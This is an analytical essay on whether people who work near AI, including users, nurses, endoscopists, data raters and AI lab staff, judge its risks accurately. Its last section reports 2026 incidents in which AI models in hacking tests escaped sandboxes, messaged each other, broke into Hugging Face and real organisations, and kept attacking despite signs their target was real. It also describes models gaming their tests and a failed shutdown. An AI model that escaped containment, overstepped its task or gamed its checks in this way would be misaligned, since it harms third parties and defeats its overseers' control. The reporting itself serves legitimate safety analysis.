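Frequent users of AI writing tools are very good at recognising text that AI has written. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read 300 English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. People who did not use AI tools for writing did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, without any training from the researchers. They beat most of the detection software tested, even when the researchers had reworded the AI's text to hide its origin.

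Voting accounts for some of that accuracy. Five judges who are each right 93% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would get about one article in 300 wrong by majority vote. But 93% is still far better than guessing. The frequent users recognised words that AI favours and judged how formal, original and clear the writing was. The researchers did not assign people to use ChatGPT for years, so those who were already good at judging prose may have been more likely to become regular users. The AI models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to spot.

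Ordinary chatbot use is good practice for recognizing AI-written text because users know where the text came from. Someone who asks for twenty emails sees twenty samples of AI prose. But a chatbot's answers don't come marked as true or false, so a user who doesn't check may never find out that one was wrong.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested the second kind of judgement in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own score by four points out of 20. A second study with 452 people had the same result. The weakest performers on tests like this usually overestimate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but that pattern disappeared when people used AI.

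Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. This may partly reflect temperament, because people who rate their own knowledge highly are likely to rate their test scores highly too. Knowledge of AI is also different from hours of use, so the result does not show that practice makes people overconfident. Still, familiarity with AI did not keep participants from misjudging their scores, and the developers who thought AI had sped them up were also wrong.

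A person who can't tell which answers are wrong will underestimate the risk of relying on them, whatever they think about AI in general. That risk is one of the few AI risks that anyone can measure today, and it depends on the tool, the task and the user's habits.

### Which dangers users notice

To see which dangers come to people's minds, Li and colleagues gave half of their participants a short description of someone using a chatbot, such as a cook looking for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and asked what could go wrong. About 27% named invented information and 28% named poor or unsatisfactory answers. Very few mentioned malicious use or how companies had collected their data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents.

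Those reports are an imperfect standard for checking people's views of risk, because journalists write about what is newsworthy, but the pattern is easy to understand. Users notice faults that appear on their screens, but nothing appears there when a stranger uses AI to deceive someone else or a company trains a model on an author's books. Non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one said that AI was "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Non-users saw a problem here that users tended to overlook, though objecting to it may be why they don't use AI.

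Some users did become more cautious because of what they had noticed. One participant who had asked AI for recipes before would not do so for the friend with the allergy, because AI makes mistakes and "It could be life and death". This is a better judgement of risk than general approval or disapproval of AI, because it distinguishes a use where an error would spoil dinner from one where it could kill someone.

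More training in AI does not obviously help people spot dangers. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students, at or near one American university. They asked how worried respondents were about 12 named risks, such as bias. Then they described ten uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, without naming any risk, and asked how risky each seemed. Students specialising in AI-related subjects were more worried about the named risks than other students, but they saw less risk in the described uses and were more willing to adopt them.

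Yu and colleagues call this underappreciation of risk, which assumes that the higher ratings were more accurate. The specialists may have had good reasons for thinking some of the systems safe, and nobody knows the correct rating for a job-matching program that exists only as a sentence in a survey. The comparison is also fragile because only 23 of the 139 came from outside the AI-focused programmes. Still, the specialists knew that AI can be biased and worried about it in principle, and they seem to have thought of it less readily when the word was missing.

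### People who know less are more willing

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) combined data from several countries with six further studies and concluded that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. This seems to contradict most of these surveys, and most people they asked had expected the reverse. The explanation was that people who know less were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need a human mind, such as writing a poem, not that they thought it more capable or less frightening. The pattern did not hold for tasks that people do not think of as distinctly human.

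Separating knowledge from use resolves part of the conflict. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or read a great deal about AI without ever using it. A survey that measures only use puts enthusiastic beginners and knowledgeable professionals in the same group.

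People can also be willing to use AI without believing it is safe. Someone who finds a chatbot magical may want to try it and fear it at the same time, much as Palm and colleagues' users strongly supported AI while staying nearly as worried as everyone else. Awe is also a poor basis for judging risk, since it depends on not knowing how AI works. If experience replaces awe with a more realistic view, as in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, the keenest newcomers should become more discerning over time.

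Some of the conflict remains, because Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits, the opposite of the ChatGPT result. Differences in how researchers measure knowledge could explain this, since people who say they understand AI would not always pass a test on it. To find out how months of use affect someone's judgement, researchers would have to keep a comparison group away from AI for just as long. METR had trouble finding developers willing to give up AI for even half of their work, which suggests that such a group would now be hard to recruit and that those who agreed would be unusual.

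## Nurses, doctors and data workers who see AI fail

People who work with a tool every day often say they notice its faults before its makers or their own managers do. Hospitals are a good place to check this because researchers can compare hospital records with what staff noticed. Here, being close to AI means working where its output takes effect, as nurses and doctors do, or grading that output for the company that makes the model, as data workers do.

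### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and it is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

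Epic put its sepsis model's accuracy at 76–83%, meaning the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an accuracy of 63%.

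| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Had sepsis | Did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test catches, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts added little, because doctors had already given antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly.

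The gap between 63% and Epic's figure comes mostly from what each side counted as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly predicting what a doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

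Epic's developers knew the model best and still overrated its usefulness. The staff who worked with it seem to have overrated it too. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes in a summary of the test that the model was less effective than Michigan's doctors had thought.

### What the nurses could see

Of every 100 patients in the Michigan data, about 18 set off an alert, and 16 of those did not have sepsis. Another four or five had sepsis but did not set off an alert. A nurse finds out about the false alarms during the shift, but when a missed patient gets sicker, nothing on the screen connects that patient with the software.

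So we should expect nurses to be good judges of how often the alarm goes off and poor judges of how much it misses. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the complaint against alert logs from four health systems. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before a system's first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. The nurses had noticed a real change, and the hospital acted on it more than a year before the accuracy test was published.

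The same logs show why a manager might have taken the complaint less seriously. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had about a third fewer patients, so total alerts rose by only 43%. A manager reading the totals would have seen a moderate increase, while nurses saw alerts per patient more than double. The researchers did not check whether the additional alerts were accurate. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the alerts may have been justified, but nurses had no quick way of telling.

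Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92%, close to the 83–86% Epic reported, while the old version scored between 65% and 84% on the same visits. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

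A nurse at Michigan might not have noticed the improvement. The researchers compared hospitals at the alert setting that catches 60% of the cases the model can score.

| Per 100 patients at Michigan | Old version, 2018–2019 | New version, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 18 | 19 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Nearly all of the difference is in the bottom row, the one nurses cannot see. Part of that difference is an artefact, because the two tests defined sepsis differently. The later one left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who became ill within an hour of arriving, before the blood test that the model needs had come back. If those patients count as missed, the 1.6 becomes about 3.4. The audit also counted sepsis only in patients who eventually got antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a patient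 whose sepsis nobody ever treated would be missing from both the nurses' memories and the researchers' data.

Experience in one hospital is also a poor guide to how well the alarm works in another. With the new version, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at a hospital in Oregon. The old version's performance also varied. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. At two county emergency departments, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that it caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Nurses who disagreed about whether the alarm was useful could therefore each have been right about their own wards.

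### Nurses' opinions of AI

Most evidence on what nurses think of AI comes from surveys by organisations that have taken a position on it. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Sixty per cent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half worked where software rated how ill each patient was, and 69% of those nurses said its ratings did not match their own. The union was bargaining over AI at the time and called for an immediate pause on introducing it in health care.

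The 69% figure doesn't show whether the nurses or the software were right, because nobody compared their ratings with what happened to the patients. Nurses see things the software leaves out, such as a patient's emotional state. But the ratings help decide how many nurses a ward gets, which gives nurses a reason to rate patients as sicker and employers a reason to prefer lower ratings. One of the union's vice-presidents described automated handover reports that left out a patient's Covid infection or severely weakened immune system. This evidence is more useful because anyone with access to the records can check it.

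*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, opens with a night in the life of a nurse called Susan. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift and spends much of it correcting their output. A patient whose accent the system cannot understand throws a shoe at the screen. Wells and Park state that Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences. A composite is a good way to learn what kinds of failure occur, but it doesn't show how often they happen, because it combines failures from many shifts into one.

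*Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, published by the nursing website Nurse.org in 2026, reports results similar to the union's. It found that 22% of nurses trusted AI to support safe patient care and about 40% distrusted it. Among nurses who used AI at work, 53% trusted it, compared with 12% of those who did not. Surveys of the general public show the same pattern, and in both cases it is unclear whether use produces trust or trust leads to use. Of the nurses whose workplace had AI tools, 60% said their employer had not trained them properly, which makes it harder for them to recognise a wrong answer.

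In McKinsey's 2026 survey of American nurses, reported in *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, accuracy was the most common worry about AI. It was named by 33%, nearly twice as many as named the next concern, a lack of human interaction. McKinsey, a management consultancy, had no union's reason to find fault with AI, so its agreement with the union makes it unlikely that the union invented the problem. The percentages deserve less trust, because the surveys evidently reached different nurses. Nurse.org found that 25% had used AI at work in the past month, whereas *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports a survey in which 32% used it daily.

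### Do managers rate AI more highly?

Staff often suspect that the people who buy AI have a higher opinion of it than the people who have to use it. No survey seems to have tested this by asking managers and bedside nurses to rate the same tool. The closest figures are Nurse.org's on how many nurses use AI. In the past month, 49% of nurses in administration and leadership had used it, compared with 18% in emergency departments and 15% in intensive care.

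If trust were related to use in both groups as it was in Nurse.org's overall results, about 32% of the leaders and 18% of the intensive-care nurses would trust AI with patient safety. This is only a guess at the gap, and it assumes that both groups use the same kind of AI, which they probably don't. A manager who has a chatbot draft a staff memo can correct it when there's time, while an intensive-care nurse may get an alarm while busy with something else. Each could form a fair opinion of AI in their own work but be wrong about AI in the other's.

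Epic's director of nursing argued for the sepsis model in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. By Epic's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a simple checklist that many hospitals had used. That can be true even though seven in eight of the model's alerts at Michigan were false, if the checklist was worse. A nurse who had never used the checklist would have no reason to appreciate the improvement, which is all that an executive comparing the two products would need to consider.

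Managers could in principle do better than nurses or researchers, because they can order an audit and see every ward, but many don't order one. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. A manager in such a hospital doesn't have a nurse's experience with the model or a researcher's data on it.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI and then without it

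Even the person who causes a harm may not notice it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can watch the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 a group led by Budzyń reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

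*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors did 795 colonoscopies without AI before they began using it and 648 without it afterwards. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The usual explanation is that doctors who are used to a marker on the screen search less carefully without one.

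None of the 19 could have noticed this decline. On average, each did 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, and would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old rate and eight at the new one. Chance alone can change that count by two or three. The patients would not know either, because a missed adenoma causes no symptoms at the time, and any cancer would appear years later with nothing to link it to that examination.

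However, the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients, a seasonal change or an existing downward trend could have caused some or all of the fall. The study compared only three months before with three months after, in one country.

A later Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a common stand-in for adenomas. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients with AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%),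 but once it was removed they did no better or worse than before, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The trial followed doctors for longer than the Polish study did and included more than three times as many colonoscopies, so it is a good reason to doubt that the Polish fall was as large as it looked. A smaller fall is still possible, because the plausible range for the experienced doctors after AI includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors also worked in a fixed order of phases, so ordinary changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill as easily as they could have created the appearance of one in Poland.

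Results for individual doctors vary so much that no doctor could tell from their own whether AI had affected their skill. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after it, on more than 200 colonoscopies each time, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7% on far fewer. The first might worry about lost skill and the second might think AI had taught them something, but both changes could be mostly chance. Finding out whether AI dulls these skills requires pooling the records of many doctors, as both groups of researchers did.

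### Errors that staff correct and never report

Even when staff notice an error, other people may never hear of it. AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines one such product, which let doctors comment on any note from within the app. Over 16 months and 50,123 visits, they commented on 467, fewer than 1%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. About 390 of the comments concerned matters that could affect safety, most often a wrong drug name, dose or instruction.

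Elsewhere in California, doctors who had agreed to check their AI notes found far more errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, to assess a sample of drafts, and the doctors returned assessments of 356. The AI had left out something important in 18% of the notes and made something up in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the doctor judged that an error could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. One note included a recommendation of aspirin for ankle pain that the doctor had not made, and another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes.

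At least 32% of the notes that doctors checked had some fault, but doctors who could comment if they chose raised a possible safety problem in only about 0.8% of visits. This ratio of 40 to 1 is rough, because the hospitals differed and may have used different products. The ratio is about 7 to 1 if only potentially serious errors are counted, so a safety team relying on voluntary comments would still badly underestimate the problem. Effort is unlikely to explain the gap, since a typical doctor took 38 seconds to complete the Davis form. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors correct errors without reporting them. Other staff then see a clean note and may conclude that the scribe is reliable.

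Checked notes are an imperfect standard too. The Davis doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, and they judged the notes from memory, usually on the same day, so they may have forgotten details the AI left out. In a wider sample, they left about 15% of the drafts unedited. That isn't in itself a sign of carelessness, since 68% of the assessed notes had no fault.

Hospitals under-report all kinds of harm, not only harm from AI. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) identified harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and later checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded it. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that about half of the events were missing. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that staff had not considered the event to be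 harm in 46% of the missing cases, and that hospitals were no better at recording serious harm than temporary harm. Staff had therefore often seen what happened and regarded it as a normal part of treatment.

Staff may not know that AI played a part in an incident. A specialist interviewed for Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* said that many AI-related safety problems stay invisible unless a user happens to report them, and that hospitals often cannot link an incident to a particular system. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake with thousands of patients at many hospitals, while each member of staff sees only one odd result.

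National records do little to combine these results. In the United States, manufacturers must report harm from medical devices but health professionals don't have to, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports about AI devices in the American database and found many important fields blank. The patient-safety organisation ECRI has now opened its own reporting network to errors by clinical AI, HIT Consultant reports. The network will collect more cases, but its voluntary reports can reveal only new kinds of failure, not how common they are, because they don't show how often the AI was used without trouble.

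### Data workers who distrust the products

Data workers write, rate and correct examples that companies use to train AI models, so they see a model's bad answers before customers do. The Communications Workers of America, an American union that wants to represent more of them, describes them as the people closest to the production of AI. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed people who rate the answers of Google's AI for a contractor, GlobalLogic, where their pay started at $16 an hour. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) shows that ten of them had become disillusioned. One thought that well-educated colleagues were underpaid to build a model that "the world doesn't need".

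SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that AI trainers complained to the Guardian about too little training, unclear instructions and very short deadlines. Some said they had to judge medical answers they were not qualified to judge. Many now warn friends and family about AI and do not let their children use it.

Low pay is a good reason to resent an employer, but it isn't evidence that the product is dangerous. The complaint about medical answers is more relevant to safety because the rater knows at first hand that someone without medical knowledge approved the advice. Users could not discover this from the finished product, and published test scores would not show it. But the rater usually does not know whether a doctor checked the same answer afterwards, how much weight the company gave the rating, or how often the released model gets such questions wrong.

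Raters may also see an unusual sample of answers. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary use, but the company sends raters mainly answers that users complained about, so half the answers they see are wrong. A rater who generalizes from these answers will estimate an error rate 25 times too high, even if they judge every answer correctly. If the company sends a random sample instead, the rater's impression could be more accurate than any customer's.

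The people who talk to reporters are a self-selected group, and the Guardian also found raters who were glad to have work. Contractors often make data workers sign non-disclosure agreements, and CWA says fear of breaking them keeps many from speaking. The public may therefore not be hearing from many contented workers or from some of those with the worst experiences, and nobody outside the companies can tell which group is larger.

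A fairer test would compare a random sample of raters' estimates of how often a released model makes a given kind of error with the rate specialists find in a random sample of its answers. The companies could do this at little cost because they have the raters' names and the answers. Outsiders could check the answers, but they would have trouble reaching a random sample of raters who were free to reply.

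## AI company staff on the dangers of their own models

Being close to AI here means building advanced models or studying their safety, usually as an employee of the company that makes them. These engineers and researchers earn far more than data workers and have access to far more information. They may use a model for months before the public does, they can read records of what it did in tests, and they hear about accidents that never reach the news. Company leaders have a mixed record of forecasting what AI would soon be able to do, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are doubtful. Judgements of how dangerous a model is are harder to check, but several accidents in 2026 exposed assumptions that staff had not questioned.

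### What insiders can see

Company staff can find faults in an unreleased model that outsiders cannot, because outsiders don't have access to it. OpenAI published an example on 20 July 2026. It had let some of its staff use an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and it monitored what the model did. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

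Two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of whom had worked at OpenAI, had based an open letter on this kind of access, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone, so staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

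### Pay, selection and silence

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, later led the group behind *AI 2027*. When he left OpenAI, the company was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former staff from the promise.

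Most employees never face such a stark choice, but anyone who owns shares in an AI company loses money if the public comes to see its products as dangerous. A warning that costs the speaker money is therefore good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. His willingness to lose his shares shows that he believed this estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate was accurate.

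AI company staff can also have financial reasons to stress the dangers of their models. Publicly calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power, and people hired to study the dangers of AI have careers that depend on others taking those dangers seriously.

AI company employees who come to find the work indefensible tend to leave, so those who stay are on average more comfortable with it. Former employees who speak publicly are disproportionately people who left unhappy. Surveys of these two groups would therefore be biased in opposite directions.

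AI company staff also face limits on what they can say. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and feared that the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an accident. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

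Outsiders cannot settle this because the disputed information is confidential. But if employees believe that a careless conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, the public will hear fewer warnings whether or not the danger has grown. The month before, by contrast, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, initially for eight weeks, for an investigation of Anthropic's own accidents.

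### What staff have said since 2024

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

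*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), an early copy of the list, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous. Six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter (46%) were anonymous. Perhaps speaking had become safer by the time of the newer statement, but its demands were also smaller, and it is easier to sign publicly when your boss has signed.

The signatories are a small, self-selected share of the people who work at these companies, so their number is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. It is also unclear from the signatures how likely the signatories think a disaster is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both want a reliable way to slow or stop AI.

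According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab "has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Axios reported this six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. A critic could call that hypocrisy, but it is also consistent with believing that rivals would press on regardless.

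Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had published an estimate of a 22% chance that people would build AI systems that take over, with no three-year limit. The newer warning is harder to score because "high" could mean 20% or 60%. If he meant 20% and no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, his Brier score will be 0.04, close to the perfect score of 0.

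Other people who have built AI see almost no danger of this kind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%. LeCun and Christiano had both spent years doing AI research inside large companies, but that experience did not lead them to the same view of the risk.

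### What staff had assumed before the accidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, companies test how good it is at hacking. For the test, they switch off some of its safeguards and confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Staff have to trust the sandbox to contain the model, but in 2026 such sandboxes failed several times.

| Accident | What staff had assumed | What happened | When the company noticed |
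|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Models in these tests could not reach the internet or pass messages to one another | They did both, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | A team saw signs in late May; OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July |
| Anthropic, from January | Tests built by an outside partner had no internet connection | Models entered the systems of real organisations in four incidents | Late July for three incidents, August for the fourth |
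| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would catch it if it did | It got through | Within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed |

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that some staff noticed the problem early. In late May an internal team saw a model reach the internet when it should not have, and models leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to models in a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical account, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July the company found a more serious intrusion into its own systems, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing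 two days later. The leaders handling that response did not realise that the models were communicating, or what this meant.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after a model in these experiments first reached the internet.

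The people nearest the tests noticed something weeks before anyone else, which is one reason to trust them. But in June the on-call staff knew that models were passing messages and probing the network, and decided it could wait. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. The company conceded only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and nobody can know whether that would have kept the models out of Hugging Face.

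OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, the same day it published its account of catching unwanted behaviour in an unreleased model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps explain both cases. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work staff considered riskiest, namely internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs. Staff caught the unwanted behaviour in that work, but the Hugging Face break-in came from a test, which was outside that focus.

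Anthropic found its own accidents only because OpenAI had made its accident public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began checking old tests on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Staff and their testing partner had believed that the tests were offline, and had told the models so, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In August staff found a fourth incident, from January, in records that their first search had missed.

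The three incidents in the first search came from six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read a thousand runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, so everyday contact with the model could hardly have taught anyone about this danger. Someone who thought each run was 99.99% safe would have been roughly right about any single run, but that figure implies about 14 accidents over 141,006 runs.

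Staff also had to revise their explanation. In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up and thought the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that they were in a simulation. It took some comfort from the newest of the three models, which had stopped when it realised its target was real. By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. When staff replayed that model's run, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried them most, kept going even after staff made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence with a bias towards finishing the task and were reckless about the harm. It regrets having made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

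Only insiders could have made either the hasty first reading or this correction, because nobody outside the company had the records. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Safety specialists design such checks, so their expertise did not guarantee that they would foresee the problem.

OpenAI had even more reason to be careful by September. It had paused some training for two weeks after the July accident and tightened its security. Its safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run, rested on two assumptions quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026): the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September, a model in training found a way onto the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found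 the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring worked as assumed and flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

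None of this can be used to calculate a Brier score, because nobody seems to have asked staff or outsiders beforehand how likely such an accident was. Accidents are also more likely to make the news than uneventful tests. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious, so its staff were right about the great majority of runs. But they were wrong to treat an unlikely failure as one they didn't need to check for.

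OpenAI concluded that models trying to cheat on their tests were a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. This resembles the gaming of grades that Christiano describes in his warning, and it supports his account of how training goes wrong. It is much weaker evidence about whether or when the result will be a takeover.

### Building AI and studying its safety

People who build AI and people who study its safety are both close to it but hold different views. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics who had published at a leading conference. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

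| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from safety research, including scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that AI can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest.

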